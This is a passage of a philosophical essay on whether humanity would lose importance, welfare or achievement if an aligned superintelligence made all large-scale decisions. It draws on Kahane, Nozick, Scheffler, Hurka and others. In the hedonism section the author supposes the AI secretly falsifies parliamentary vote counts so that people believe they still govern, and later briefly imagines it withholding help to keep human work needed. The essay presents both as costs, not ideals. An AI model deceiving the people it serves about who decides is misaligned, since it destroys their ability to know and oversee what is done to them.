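Other philosophers hold that importance requires both causal influence and a difference to value. Kahane calls this the Combined view and attributes it to Robert Nozick. Nozick wrote that an important event is one whose effects make a large difference to value or meaning, and that a valuable thing without such effects, such as chess, isn't important. Benatar seems to agree, since his examples of lives with significance on Earth include Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot, whose effects were vast and terrible.

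The orbit device is no objection to the Combined view. Moving lifeless planets makes no difference to value, so Nozick and Benatar can agree that it wouldn't make anyone important. To refute them, Kahane has to find something that is important in a domain without having effects throughout it.

He begins by asking why the spread of a thing's effects should matter. The mayor of New York is more important than the governor of Alaska, although Alaska is far larger, because the mayor can affect more people's lives. This suggests that wide influence matters only because it reaches more things of value. It is hard to see why the same amount of good should count for less when it happens in one place.

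Benatar argues that nothing we do on Earth has any effect beyond it, so we have no significant impact on the broader universe, and therefore life on Earth has no significance beyond our planet. Kahane answers that "the broader universe" could mean the whole universe or only the rest of it. Even if we have no effect on the rest, we may still make a difference to the whole, because we are part of it. Making a difference also doesn't always involve causing something. When a very tall man walks into a room, the average height there goes up, even though he hasn't changed anyone's height.

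Kahane's main example is a modestly pleasant life that ends in a short period of extraordinary suffering. The suffering has no effect on the years before it, but it makes the whole life much worse, and any account of that life would have to include it. Similarly, it would matter greatly to the history of the world whether humanity's last decade was peaceful or agonising, even though no human events would follow it. If someone replies that the suffering *causes* the life as a whole to be worse, Kahane answers that what we do on Earth then also causes the universe as a whole to be better or worse, so the Combined view no longer conflicts with his argument.

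Kahane also discusses masterpieces that nobody read. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to destroy his work after his death, and Brod ignored the request. If Brod had obeyed, Kafka would not have influenced later writers, but Kahane thinks he would still have been an extraordinarily important literary figure, without anyone knowing it. There may be real cases too, such as *Messiah*, a manuscript by Bruno Schulz that disappeared in the Holocaust.

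The unread manuscripts are a less convincing counterexample to the Combined view than the suffering at the end of a life. A defender of the view can say that an unread novel was great and *would have been* important if it had survived, as people say of a promising formula that burned in a laboratory fire before anyone could copy it. Nobody would say that the suffering would have been important if it had had further effects.

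Someone might object that the suffering matters to a life because one person lives through the whole life, whereas nobody lives through the whole universe. Humanity's last decade is a better comparison, because no single person lives through all of world history either. If how that decade goes matters to world history, then an event can be important within a domain without changing the rest of it. This refutes the Combined view, unless its defenders are willing to say that an agonising last decade would be unimportant.

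Benatar also objects that we could have more value than anything else in the universe and still not have much. He compares us to the bowhead whale, which can live for perhaps two centuries. Even if this were the longest lifespan in the universe, it would be very short by the standards of cosmic time. Kahane replies that being alone makes us more important without making us more valuable, and that the whale comparison supports his view. The whale's lifespan is a tiny part of the age of the universe, but if we are alone, the value on Earth is all the value in the universe.

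### People and a machine without experiences

None of these philosophers applies the debate to an aligned superintelligence in the works discussed here, so this application extends Kahane's account. Suppose the superintelligence has no experiences, nothing is good or bad for it, and the only other minds in the universe are those of people and animals. All intrinsic value then lies in their lives. According to the Solitary Significance argument, humanity is as important as anything can be, even though the superintelligence makes every large-scale decision. On the Causal Impact and Combined views, humanity is unimportant on that scale.

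This view sounds less strange given that important things are supposed to deserve attention. A newborn baby in intensive care makes no decisions, but everything the staff do around her cot is for her sake. People would be in a similar position if the superintelligence had nobody else to look after.

People in the scenario would also do more than a newborn does, because their personal choices would still partly determine how good their lives are. If no value exists outside those lives, such choices help determine how good the universe is. Kahane notes that much of our difference to the value of the universe comes through ordinary causes and effects here on Earth. The Value Impact view also gives a reason to want a superintelligence without experiences, which Yudkowsky wanted for other reasons. Such a machine could take over humanity's decisions without adding lives that compete with human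 ones for attention.

However, the machine would also be very important. Danaher's fraction counts only the value a thing has, whereas Kahane also counts the value it brings about. In the invented numbers used earlier, the future was worth 40 if humanity ran its own affairs and 95 if an aligned superintelligence ran them. If we leave animals aside, the future would be worse by 55 without the machine and by 95 without people. But if people would have died out without the machine, the future would be worse by 95 without it too. The machine would then be exactly as important as humanity, even though humanity's importance would be as great as possible.

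Being the most important thing in the universe may also be less satisfying than it sounds. Kahane says it would be a lucky accident and nothing to be proud of, since even a glimmer of snail-like sentience would be precious in a universe with no other sentience. Importance that comes from this kind of luck doesn't reflect anyone's agency, so people who wanted to steer the future may not care about having it.

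A machine without experiences might still have value. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that digital minds could lack many conscious experiences and still have strong desires. On a desire theory of welfare, a superintelligence with such desires might have welfare, perhaps an enormous amount, and people would no longer hold all the value there is. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists, most of whom doubted that a computer system could have welfare without subjective experience. But Caviola and Saad add that the respondents' comments didn't reflect the existing literature very well, and that the respondents may have underrated the opposing arguments.

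By contrast, a machine's greater intelligence does not by itself make humanity less important. *Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution* (Cambria, Mao and colleagues, 2026) places AI in a series of blows to humanity's central position. The earlier blows were cosmic, biological and psychological, and this one concerns our position as the most intelligent beings. Kahane thinks the cosmic blow never threatened our importance, because it makes no difference where in the universe we live. He could say much the same about a machine surpassing us in intelligence, as long as the machine has no value of its own and we consider only the value that each contains.

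### One part in a million

A superintelligence might also create digital minds that do have experiences. Suppose that over the whole history of the universe, people realise 1 unit of value and these minds realise 999,999. Kahane mentions two ways to measure the difference something makes. We can ask what share of the actual value is due to it, or how much value would be missing if it had never existed. He doesn't need to choose between these measures when humanity is alone, because they give the same answer, but in this example they give different answers.

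If humanity's share is measured by the value of human lives themselves, it is one unit out of 1,000,000. People live exactly as well as they would have without the digital minds, but their cosmic importance has almost vanished.

The counterfactual measure gives different results for different generations. If the people who built the superintelligence had never existed, and nobody else would have built one, there would have been no digital minds and nearly all the value would be missing. If humanity would also have died out without the superintelligence, and we ignore the small amount of value realised before it, this founding generation is responsible for all of the value. The result is very different for everyone born afterwards, even if together they account for half of the human unit. If none of them had been born, the superintelligence would still have created its digital minds and the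 universe would have lacked half a unit, so all the later generations together are responsible for one part in two million.

The superintelligence gets nearly all of this kind of credit too, since without it there would be no digital minds, and so do the founders' grandparents and the first fish to breathe air. The credits add up to far more than the total value. The founders could also lose their credit just because a rival company would have built much the same machine a year later, since their absence would then have made little difference, though humanity as a whole would still get full credit. Kahane acknowledges that several causes usually contribute to one outcome, but he sets the matter aside because his own argument doesn't depend on it. Here, how credit is divided among those causes determines whether humanity is responsible for everything or for almost nothing. That division depends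 partly on whether building an AI earns its makers credit for what it goes on to do.

The result also depends on how we combine value. Kahane mentions that on some views the value of a whole is the average of what it contains rather than the sum. On such a view, if each digital mind has a life exactly as good as a human one, removing the later generations leaves the average unchanged, so those generations have no importance on the counterfactual measure.

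A ratio of a million to one is far from what experts expect in the near future. The median estimates in Caviola and Saad's survey suggest that within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds could collectively have the welfare capacity of a billion humans. With about eight billion people alive, humans would still have eight ninths of the combined capacity. To bring the human share down to one in a million, digital minds would need the capacity of roughly eight million billion people, which is conceivable only over much longer periods or with far more computing power. These estimates cover how much welfare digital minds could have, and the experts reached no consensus on whether their lives would be good or bad on balance. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

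If the digital minds do live well, it isn't obvious that humanity should regret becoming less important. Humanity's share falls in the example only because 999,999 units of good have been added, and nobody's life has become worse. The surest way to protect our importance would have been to stop those lives from existing. Kahane makes a similar point about scientists. There is nothing wrong with a researcher hoping to be the one who cures cancer, but it is vicious for her to want nobody to find the cure if she doesn't.

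### A universe full of minds

Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that there probably exists a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences prevail on the largest scale. They might be alien civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or people running a simulation in which we live. One of his reasons is that the universe may be infinite, in which case it should contain infinitely many civilisations. He is much less confident that the part of the universe we can observe contains other civilisations, which he thinks is far from certain and arguably not even likely.

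Kahane's cosmic scale includes places that nobody from Earth could ever reach. If Bostrom is right about the host, humanity has probably never been important on that scale and would lose nothing there by letting a superintelligence run our part of the universe. In an infinite universe, the superintelligence might not be important either, because any finite amount of value is a vanishing share of an infinite total. Someone who minds losing importance to an AI must therefore be thinking of a smaller domain, such as the region that ships from Earth could reach, where humanity may well be alone.

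A single mind of great value could reduce our importance as much as a crowd could. Kahane argues that if God exists and has infinite value, human value is negligible in comparison, which reverses the common belief that we matter only if there is a God. A superintelligence with a far richer inner life than ours would have the same effect to a lesser degree. Mawson, in *Theism and meaning in life*, disagrees with Kahane. He defines objective significance as how valuable something is relative to suitable comparators, and he argues that on certain assumptions our lives may be more significant if God exists. A defender of human importance could borrow this definition and say that a superintelligence isn't a suitable comparator for people. But cosmic significance was supposed to compare us with everything, so restricting the comparison would change the question.

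Kahane concedes that if the universe is full of intelligent life, extensive causal influence may be the only way for us to be cosmically important. Similarly, individuals on Earth nearly always become important on a world scale by affecting a great many others. His disagreement with Benatar and Nozick therefore makes little practical difference in a crowded universe. All three can say that humanity would need to change the lives of other intelligent beings to be cosmically important, and in the scenario only the superintelligence could do that.

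People might still have one large effect, by creating the superintelligence. Bostrom argues that humanity has reason to make any superintelligence it builds a good "cosmic citizen", one that respects the norms of the host and contributes to the good of its other members. If humanity succeeded, beings in distant galaxies might one day be better off because of what people did on Earth. But only the people who design the superintelligence could have that effect. Anyone born later would have no comparable way to become important on the cosmic scale, unless the superintelligence's influence somehow counted as theirs too.

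## The view that what counts is how well people's lives go

Someone can accept that humanity would lose its importance under an aligned superintelligence and still ask why that would be bad. For people who judge a future by how well human lives go, the loss is bad only if it harms someone, and it is surprisingly hard to find a person it would harm.

Suppose a woman repairs violins, swims in a lake before work, argues with her brother about football, and is slowly teaching her granddaughter the violin. In one future, a council of elected humans decides how to settle the Andromeda galaxy, and in another, an aligned superintelligence decides. The parts of her life described here are the same in both. If the second future is worse for her, the difference must lie in some other part of her life.

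The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. One future is worse for people than another only if people's lives go worse in it.
2. People's lives go at least as well in the scenario as they would if humanity made the large decisions itself.
3. So the scenario is no worse for people than a future that humanity steers.

The first premise is close to a truism, provided "worse for people" isn't confused with worse in some other way. The second looks strong too, because a human council would make mistakes, and might even start a war over Andromeda that eventually reached the lake. But the scenario guarantees only that people's lives are long, free and happy, and whether anything else makes a life go better depends on what welfare is.

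### Hedonism and the experience machine

For a hedonist, people in the scenario lose something only if they feel a loss, so the violin repairer, who never thinks about Andromeda, loses nothing. Others might grieve for humanity's old position or find four centuries without large decisions dull. A hedonist counts such feelings as harms of the same kind as toothache, so the pleasures of a safe and healthy life could easily outweigh them.

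Hedonists also have to accept the less comfortable conclusion that deceiving people can be better than telling them the truth. Suppose the AI lets people believe that they are still in charge. A parliament debates Andromeda for months, and the AI falsifies the vote count to match what it had already decided. If nobody ever finds out, and people enjoy the debates, a hedonist has to prefer this to an honest arrangement in which people know the truth and mind it. Most of us would say that the deceived citizens have lost something, even though they will never notice.

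Nozick used the experience machine to make the same point about a whole life. He thought we would refuse to plug in because we want to do certain things and be a certain sort of person, rather than just have the experience of doing so. If he is right, hedonism is false, and a happy future may still lack something.

People in the scenario need not resemble the user of the experience machine. The violins are real, and so is the granddaughter, who would notice if her grandmother stopped turning up. Nobody deceives the violin repairer about who runs the galaxy, and her actions have the effects she intends, although they don't decide much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that very few philosophers think a life in the machine is even a candidate for being meaningful. The usual explanations are that its user has no contact with reality or with other people, but the violin repairer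 has contact with both.

Nozick also briefly imagined a "result machine", which is closer to this scenario. It produces in the real world whatever results its user would have produced. This removes the objection that nothing really happens, but he still found such machines disturbing because they would live our lives for us. An aligned superintelligence is something like a result machine for a civilisation, since it achieves what humanity would have worked for, or something better, without humanity doing the work. But it takes over only the large decisions. The violin repairer would not have been settling Andromeda herself, so the AI isn't living any part of her life for her. A theory of individual welfare is little help in deciding whether the AI is living humanity's life.

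### Desire theories

On a desire theory, people lose something if, and only if, they want humanity to shape the future. The violin repairer doesn't want this, so she loses nothing here. Her brother has read about the stars since he was six and wants people to decide what happens to them. That desire goes unmet, so his life goes worse in that respect, even if he is cheerful. How much worse depends on how strongly he wants it and how much of his life he has built around it. He may still be much better off than he would be under the council, since he also wants to live to four hundred.

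If someone wants people in charge only because he expects them to look after the galaxy well, an AI that looks after it well gives him what he wanted. Similarly, a woman who joins a school board to get the roof mended loses nothing when somebody mends it without her. Once the AI turns out to do better, only a desire for human control for its own sake is still frustrated. Some theories count only the desires people would have if they were fully informed, and on those theories some people's wish to steer would probably not count.

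Desire theorists also disagree about which desires count toward a person's welfare. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. If the stranger recovers years later, when Parfit has forgotten him, it seems odd to say that Parfit's life has gone better. One response is to count only desires about the person's own life. The brother's wish is about distant stars over millions of years, so it may not count either. It has a better claim to count if he sees himself as part of a joint human effort, because the fate of that effort is then partly a fact about his life.

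The AI might notice his frustration and offer to remove the wish. On the simplest desire theory, this would remove his loss, just as a man who stops wanting to be taller no longer suffers from being short. Few people would say the same about a widower who takes a pill to stop missing his wife. He no longer wants her back, but she was worth missing, and the pill seems only to hide his loss.

Desire theorists can explain part of this reaction. The widower probably wants to go on missing his wife, so the pill frustrates a desire about his own desires. The brother may also want to keep caring about the stars. Desire theorists can also disregard attitudes that result from manipulation, such as those of a prisoner whose guards have trained him to love his cell.

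These explanations don't apply to children who grow up without the wish, since nobody has manipulated them or overridden anything they wanted. As with Yudkowsky's new people who aren't bothered by the Minds, a desire theorist has to say that the loss is gone, and anyone who thinks it is only hidden has adopted an objective theory instead. The disagreement is then about whether influence is more like a wife or a few inches of height.

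### What an objective list would have to include

For objective theorists, whether the scenario harms people depends on which goods are on their list, not on what people feel or want. Friendship and pleasure are available in the scenario, perhaps more than ever, as is a good deal of knowledge, and people have autonomy in their personal lives. None of the familiar lists includes belonging to a species that runs its part of the universe, which would be an odd item because the others describe how an individual's life goes. An objective theorist who thinks the scenario harms people has to defend adding it or show that an existing item, such as achievement, requires influence.

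Losing influence might also lower people's welfare by making their lives less meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers reduce meaning in life to a kind of objective well-being, which would make any loss of meaning a loss of welfare. Most philosophers reject this reduction. One reason is that Van Gogh's life seems to have gained meaning when people came to admire his paintings after his death, though his welfare could hardly have improved by then. If meaning can change while welfare stays the same, people in this scenario could lose some meaning without losing any welfare.

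### Accepting insignificance

People who find the loss of importance harmless can draw on philosophers who thought, long before anyone worried about superintelligence, that we should give up wanting to be important. In *The Meanings of Lives*, Wolf (2007) accepts that humanity is insignificant in the universe. Kahane quotes her as calling the desire to be important "unsatisfiable" and saying that we have to come to terms with this. She advises us to stop living as though we were the centre of things. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) quotes her as saying that a life devoted to something valuable outside oneself fits our insignificance, whereas a purely self-centred life doesn't. Such a life won't make a person important to the universe, but it gives her a way to think about her life when she imagines a point of view from which she doesn't matter.

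The violin repairer could follow this advice as easily under a superintelligence as under a council. But Wolf was writing about something she thought nobody could ever have, and it is sensible to stop wanting the impossible. People in the scenario have lost something humanity might have had, at least in the region its ships could reach. Giving up a wish because somebody else now has what they wished for is closer to resignation.

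Joshua Lewis Thomas raises a second difficulty in *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?* He accepts that awareness of our insignificance might lead us to care about good things outside our own lives. But he objects that this explains only why people take up projects that happen to be meaningful, not why they want their lives to be meaningful. In this scenario, a person who cares only that good things happen should be delighted that a superintelligence is bringing so many of them about. If she is still dissatisfied, she wants some of the good to come from her, a desire that Wolf's explanation doesn't cover.

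Bernard Williams's criticism in *The Human Prejudice* is more radical. He argues that people who feel cosmically insignificant think they have failed a test when there is no test. He thinks Bertrand Russell made this mistake when he wrote mournfully about the tiny Earth and the pitiless expanses around it. In a universe that nobody is watching, human activities can matter or fail to matter only from our own point of view, and from there they matter a great deal. If Williams is right, the violin repairer has no reason to worry about her cosmic standing.

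Kahane replies that we can judge significance on the cosmic scale without a cosmic observer, because taking up the cosmic standpoint only means leaving nothing out of the comparison. Everest, for example, is the highest mountain on Earth although nobody has looked at every mountain at once. Kahane also responds to the suspicion that the subject is vain. He grants that it may be childish to fantasise about being a hero, but says that some people are heroes, and that most people who worry about significance would settle for not being insignificant.

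Kahane's reply seems logically right to me, so defenders of the welfare view would do better to call cosmic insignificance harmless than nonsense.

Williams isn't a reliable ally for them either. At the end of his essay, he imagines benevolent and reasonable aliens who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence leads to trouble, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our peculiarities. Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the utilitarians among the collaborators. He thinks the resisters' slogan, "Defend humanity", appeals to an ethical idea we already have, loyalty to our own species. So it might matter to us who runs human affairs, even though it has no cosmic significance.

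His aliens take away people's culture and personal choices, which the AI in the scenario leaves alone, so a resister who objects only to that loss would not object to the AI. But a resister who objects to being managed at all won't be persuaded by hearing that he will be better off, because the collaborators have already told him that.

### Do most people have any influence to lose?

Some writers on AI defend a more down-to-earth version of the welfare view. They point out that nearly everyone already lives without influence over civilisation. If a typical worker didn't do her job, somebody almost identical would. Her purchases don't move prices and her vote almost never changes a result. Scientists she has never met develop the technologies that change her life, and nobody asks whether she wants them. Even her children get their beliefs more from the culture around them than from her.

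Powerful people have little more control over the future than anyone else. A billionaire may speed up a technology but can't do much about cultural trends, and a prime minister may be unable to influence either. Humanity as a whole has never had a reliable way to pass on its values, so people three centuries ago would find many of ours bizarre. Yet most people are reasonably content, and find meaning in their families and hobbies. If distant bankers and officials already decide so much of their lives, it is hard to see why they should mind a machine doing so instead, especially if it does a better job.

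This argument is persuasive about daily life. Its defenders can apply it even to futures in which AIs care only moderately about people, and it is stronger when the AI is fully aligned. However, people have always put up with some harmful things, such as toothache, so the fact that they have always put up with having little influence doesn't show that this is harmless. The argument also wrongly equates very little influence with none.

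Suppose, for example, that a vote has one chance in ten million of deciding an election, and the better government would give each of fifty million people one extra good day. Voting for the better side then gives other people five good days on average, which is one ten-millionth of fifty million. If an AI would choose the better policy whatever anyone did, voting would give them no extra good days. Kahane similarly distinguishes being too unimportant to be worth mentioning, as nearly everybody is, from having no importance at all, which is rare.

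People can also share in influence that others hold. A baker in Ohio in 1969 could sensibly have said that "we" had landed on the Moon, because she paid taxes towards it and her daughter could have grown up to be an engineer. In the scenario, no child can grow up to make the large decisions. Replacing human decision-makers with a machine could therefore take something from the baker, even though she never made such a decision herself.

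Belonging to the group that holds power doesn't always give a person a share in it, though. A medieval serf was the same species as the lord who decided everything for him, but unlike the baker, he had no way to take part in decisions or remove the people in charge. Many people alive today are somewhere between the two. For those nearest the serf, the argument that nothing much would change is about right.

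### Whether good lives depend on humanity's future

The violin repairer seemed to lose nothing because I described only her days. A good life might also depend on things outside them, and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler has the best-known argument that it does.

In *The Afterlife*, lectures that became part of his book *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks how you would react if you learned that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. You would live a normal lifespan and never experience the disaster. Scheffler thinks hardly anyone would be indifferent, which suggests that we care about more than our own experiences, as Nozick thought. He also expects many activities to lose their appeal. Someone looking for a cure for cancer would have less reason to continue, because a cure may be decades away and would benefit people only briefly. He expects building,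 political reform and perhaps scholarship to lose their appeal too.

Horror at our loved ones' deaths might explain all this, so Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Nobody in that world need die early, but the last generation sinks into apathy, and even food, music and sex lose much of their attraction. Scheffler finds this broadly believable. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. We carry on with ours even though everyone now alive will die, so if the conjecture is true, the existence of future strangers matters more to us in some respects than our own survival.

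Scheffler suggests that we may think of a good life as one with a place in a chain of generations, so we can't assume that reading a novel or eating an excellent meal would be worth as much to people who had no generations after them. This is a problem for anyone who infers from pleasant days that a life is going well.

But humanity has a future in this scenario, and probably a safer one than it has now. We can adapt Scheffler's test by supposing that, thirty days after your death, an aligned superintelligence will permanently take over the large decisions and people will go on living well. A cancer researcher would still have patients to save in the meantime, and a novelist would still have readers. The news would mainly discourage people whose projects aim to set humanity's long-term direction, such as someone drafting a constitution for the settlement of other planets. Far fewer people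 would be discouraged by this news than by news of the asteroid.

In the asteroid case, the cancer researcher would stop working because her work could no longer achieve its purpose. She would also stop once the AI is in charge, but because the AI had achieved that purpose by eliminating the disease.

Scheffler also thinks that valuing something normally involves seeing reasons to help preserve it, and that part of the sadness of death is that we can no longer act on those reasons. People in the scenario would be unable to act on them while still alive, at least for anything the AI protects on a large scale. Unlike the dying, they would have the comfort of knowing that it was safe. Some things would still depend on them, though. Scheffler describes people who take part in a tradition as custodians of its values, and an AI can't do all of that work for them. It could store every recording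 of a language, but the language would stay alive only if people kept speaking it.

Scheffler admits that his conjecture is speculative. Gray (2017) argues in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling* that value and meaning might survive robustly in both of Scheffler's imagined worlds. James's characters may also despair because they expected humanity to continue, and people who had always known they were the last generation might cope better. Scheffler doubts this, and thinks such people would lack confidence from the start. It is more plausible that growing up with a superintelligence would help people cope with it. Children who did so would still have descendants to look forward to, and might find the idea of humans running a galaxy as strange as we find the divine right of kings.

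Even if people had enough other worthwhile projects to make up for the ones they lost, they could still be right to lament the loss. A couple who couldn't have children may be right to feel sad about that, even if their lives are as good as any parent's. The violin repairer's brother could likewise admit that his life is as good as it would have been under the council and still regret that people no longer decide what becomes of the stars. A defender of the welfare view can agree that his regret is appropriate, but then has to explain what he regrets if his life is no worse.

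## The view that a good life requires achievement and contribution

Perfectionists judge a life by how far it develops and exercises human capacities. They can therefore explain how a happy life under an aligned superintelligence might still fall short, because the person had too little use for those capacities. They worry that when nothing difficult depends on people, people will stop doing difficult things or will do them to no purpose. They can have this worry without valuing importance for its own sake.

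Suppose a mathematician, Ruth, spends six years proving a conjecture about prime numbers, then learns that an AI proved it in four seconds the day before she finished. Her own proof is correct and she copied nothing. Most people would feel sorry for her, but it is hard to say exactly what she has lost.

### Which capacities count

The philosopher Thomas Hurka developed one of the most detailed modern versions of the view in his book *Perfectionism*. He counts the capacities that people have as living things and couldn't lack while still being human. This excludes being made of atoms, which is also true of nonliving things. He doesn't count every capacity that sets people apart from other animals, because those include skill at cheating. The capacities that qualify are those of the body, of theoretical reason, which people use to understand the world, and of practical reason, which they use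 to form aims and carry them out.

Critics ask why a capacity should be worth developing just because it belongs to human nature. Hurka defends his theory partly by how well its conclusions fit our judgements about good lives, and someone who doubts his theory of human nature can still agree that understanding and achievement are good.

Hurka also thinks that some uses of reason are worth more than others. Knowing how many blades of grass grow on a lawn is worth little because it explains hardly anything else, whereas a law of physics explains a great deal. He treats aims similarly, giving more weight to those that organise many others. Suppose, for illustration, that each aim earns one point for itself and one for every aim that serves it. Sixteen unrelated aims then earn 16 points. If the sixteen are instead one theorem, three lemmas (smaller results that the theorem needs) and four steps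 for each lemma, they earn 43, because the theorem gets 16, each lemma gets 5 and each step gets 1. The AI's proof on Monday doesn't change Ruth's score, because the score depends only on how many aims she has and which of them serve others.

### Why difficulty and competence matter

In *Achievement*, Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement is a difficult process in which a person competently brings about a product. The product may be separate from the process, such as a vaccine, or it may be the finished performance, as with a dance.

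For Bradford, something is difficult if it takes a lot of effort, so tying a shoelace can be an achievement for someone recovering from a stroke. Competence requires the person to understand how her actions lead to the result, which rules out luck. If Ruth had shaken a box of letter tiles for six years and eventually tipped out a valid proof, she would have worked hard without achieving anything.

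Bradford explains the value of achievement by adding the will to the perfectionist's list of capacities, since people exercise it whenever they make an effort. But a genius who found the proof easily would then seem to achieve less than Ruth. Counting earlier training as effort can partly answer this objection. Effort doesn't always add value, though. For example, someone who digs a ditch with a teaspoon when a spade is available deserves no extra credit.

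If Ruth had known all along that an AI could prove the theorem in four seconds, her six years of work might look needless. They were needless if she only wanted the world to have a proof, since she could have asked the AI for one. But if she wanted to work out for herself why the theorem is true, asking would have defeated the purpose, just as taking the bus would for someone who wants to run a marathon.

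### The achievement gap

Danaher and Sven Nyholm, a philosopher who works on the ethics of AI, argue that automation can open an "achievement gap" at work. *Meaning in Life in AI Ethics*, a review of the debate by Nyholm and Rüther (2023), explains that Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by the value of what a person produces, how large a part she plays in causing it, how much effort it takes, and whether she does it voluntarily.

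Automation can reduce the first three even for people who keep their jobs. Many of them may end up following an AI's instructions, or prompting and maintaining the systems that do the main work. The problem can also affect the people who design an AI. AlphaGo's programmers built a remarkable system, but they didn't work out the moves it used to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

When machines outperform people at one job, that doesn't necessarily mean people have fewer chances to achieve things overall. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits of π that he had calculated by hand, with a mistake at the 527th. Machines have since taken over such calculations, and mathematicians have moved on to harder problems. In the superintelligence scenario, however, the AI is better at the harder problems too.

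Ruth meets most of Danaher and Nyholm's conditions. She made an enormous effort, she produced the proof herself, and she may have worked more freely than mathematicians do now, since nobody in the scenario needs a salary. The value of what she produced is harder to establish, because the world already had the theorem.

### Discovery and service

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Lederman distinguishes two things that someone like Ruth might be sorry to lose. He grew up thinking of scientists as heroes, and since the release of ChatGPT he has had fits of dread about a world in which machines do all the work.

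One possible loss is discovery, meaning being the first to find something out. Discoveries are scarce because each can be made only once. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole a month after Roald Amundsen and lamented that he had got there "without the reward of priority". Lederman used to believe that discovery was good in itself, but he now thinks discoveries matter for what they bring, such as the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself, or the solution to a practical problem. He imagines that an alien discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. Fleming's life would seem no worse, because he still saved an enormous number of people.

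The example shows that being first isn't what made Fleming's life valuable, but it is less comforting for Ruth than it seems. Fleming saved lives because the alien hadn't shared penicillin with anyone on Earth. Ruth's situation is closer to one in which the alien delivered it to every hospital the day before Fleming's discovery. Fleming would still have had the joy and understanding, but his work would have saved nobody.

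He would then have lost what Lederman calls service, work that meets other people's significant needs and wants. Lederman thinks service, unlike discovery, is good in itself and makes the worker's life go better. He mentions the young Karl Marx, who wrote in 1844 that people fully realise their nature by producing what others need. On that view, the end of needed work would be a catastrophe for people, however comfortable they were.

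Lederman agrees that the end of service would be a loss, but he thinks love, friendship and wonderful new art could more than compensate for it. In his view, pessimists forget how bad most work is. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, wrote a widely shared post in praise of "lying flat" after giving up on finding a job that left him time for himself. Lederman also thinks it is narcissistic to regret the end of disease because you lose the chance to be a hero.

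The charge of narcissism is fair against someone who wants diseases to continue so that she can cure them, but a doctor can be delighted that nobody is ill and still miss being useful. Lederman allows for this himself when he describes his in-laws' valley in the Italian Alps, where young people no longer speak the local dialects, which have words for every stage of preparing a chestnut. The old people grieve, but they don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

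This also explains how the violin repairer's brother can regret humanity's loss of influence without being worse off overall. A person can lose one good, gain more of others, and still reasonably miss the one they lost.

### Excellence and contribution

Ruth's proof is excellent but contributes almost nothing. Excellence means exercising a capacity to a high degree, whereas a contribution makes other people better off than they would have been without it. A man with a rare blood type who gives a pint of blood may save a life without exercising any skill. Scripter (2026) reports in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* that Gheaus and Herzog list excellence and social contribution as separate goods that people get from work, along with community and recognition.

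People can still excel after losing influence. Suppose an AI proves a theorem on Monday and Ruth proves it independently on Tuesday. Her reasoning is as good as it would have been without the AI's proof, but she can't contribute the theorem because people already have it.

In an intermediate case, the AI could have proved the theorem but didn't, and engineers use Ruth's proof to design a safer bridge. Her work helps people, just as a surgeon saves a patient even if a better surgeon was on call. But the patient would have lived anyway, and the engineers could have asked the AI, so this case will not satisfy people who want others to depend on them. The AI could refuse to help so that Ruth's work became necessary, but then people would have to use the less safe bridge until she finished.

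Cordasco and Véliz consider a society that excludes AI entirely to protect people's work. They object that people would know they were useful only because of a policy designed to keep them useful, and that knowing this would damage their self-esteem. Even if it did not, the policy would create a need for their work that society could remove at any time.

Smaller contributions are harder for AI to replace. A student may want to learn from Ruth in particular, even though the AI explains things better, just as the child wants her own father to read to her. Bostrom suggests that loving parents might hand even child-rearing over to machines that never lose patience. Lederman is less sure, because the value people get from looking after each other might outweigh a robot's greater skill. If he is right, people will still be able to contribute to the lives of those close to them, though not to solving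 problems as large as those Fleming worked on.

A perfectionist can value Ruth's proof even if it helps nobody. In *Work and Play in the Shadow of AI*, Tasioulas (2024) describes achievement as the exercise of human powers in meeting difficult challenges "for a worthwhile end". Understanding prime numbers could be such an end whether or not anyone needs Ruth to understand them. But if an end is worthwhile only when it helps others, Ruth achieved much less than she would have a week earlier.

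### A life of games

If excellence is enough, people could find it in games. Bernard Suits defends this idea in *The Grasshopper*, a philosophical dialogue whose hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who plays all summer and starves in winter. Suits defines playing a game as voluntarily attempting to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts rules against carrying it there, because without them there would be no game.

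The Grasshopper imagines a utopia in which machines meet every need and have answered every scientific question, and he concludes that playing games would be the only thing left to do. Someone who insisted on working out an already answered scientific question for himself would also be playing a game. On this view, Ruth was playing a game too, if she knew she could ask the AI and chose not to.

Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* draws on Suits to argue that people should withdraw from work into a life of games. Danaher thinks that work is structurally bad, that technology is making it worse, and that a life of play would allow people to flourish. His proposal covers chess, sport and virtual worlds, all activities in which the players know the stakes are trivial. He accepts that these activities add nothing of great value to the world, but thinks they still give people room to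 plan, be brave, play fair and show ingenuity.

Hurka's perfectionism supports much of this. A chess champion has many layers of aims, each serving the next, so her play can score as highly as Ruth's proof even though checkmate is worth nothing in itself. But Hurka grants that an equally difficult activity with a valuable goal would be better. Ordinary work often has such a goal. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Work, Play, Reality* emphasises how different forms of work sustain the common good, to which a game of chess adds little.

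Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther think games can't fill the gap in meaning that Danaher describes. They imagine that the gods change Sisyphus's punishment so that his rock rolls back down a million times and then stays at the top. His task now has a reachable goal and an artificial obstacle, so it is a game by Danaher's definition. Knell and Rüther doubt that this gives it any meaning.

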